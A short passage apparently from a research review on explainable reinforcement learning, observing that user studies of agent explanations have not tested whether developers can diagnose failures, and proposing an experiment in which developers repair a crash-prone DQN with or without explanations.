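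### Testing explanations with developers

None of these studies specifically recruited developers who debug agents. In 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic said they hoped to find out whether counterfactuals help experts more. The two user studies in Gajcin's 2025 thesis, on RACCER and semifactuals, again used participants from Prolific.

Other work from 2025 also didn't test whether explanations help people diagnose failures. EMAI ranks the agents in a team by importance. Its survey asked people whether the results helped identify flaws, but didn't test whether they could find any. The AXIS experiments used a language model instead of people to judge explanations of driving decisions.

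A study could ask developers to repair a DQN that crashes too often, giving explanations to only half of them. It would then compare the crash rates of the two groups' repaired agents, because a developer can understand what the agent should have done and still make the wrong repair. For example, a developer who learns that the agent should have braked might raise the penalty for a crash, but this has no effect if the training program clips every negative reward to −1.
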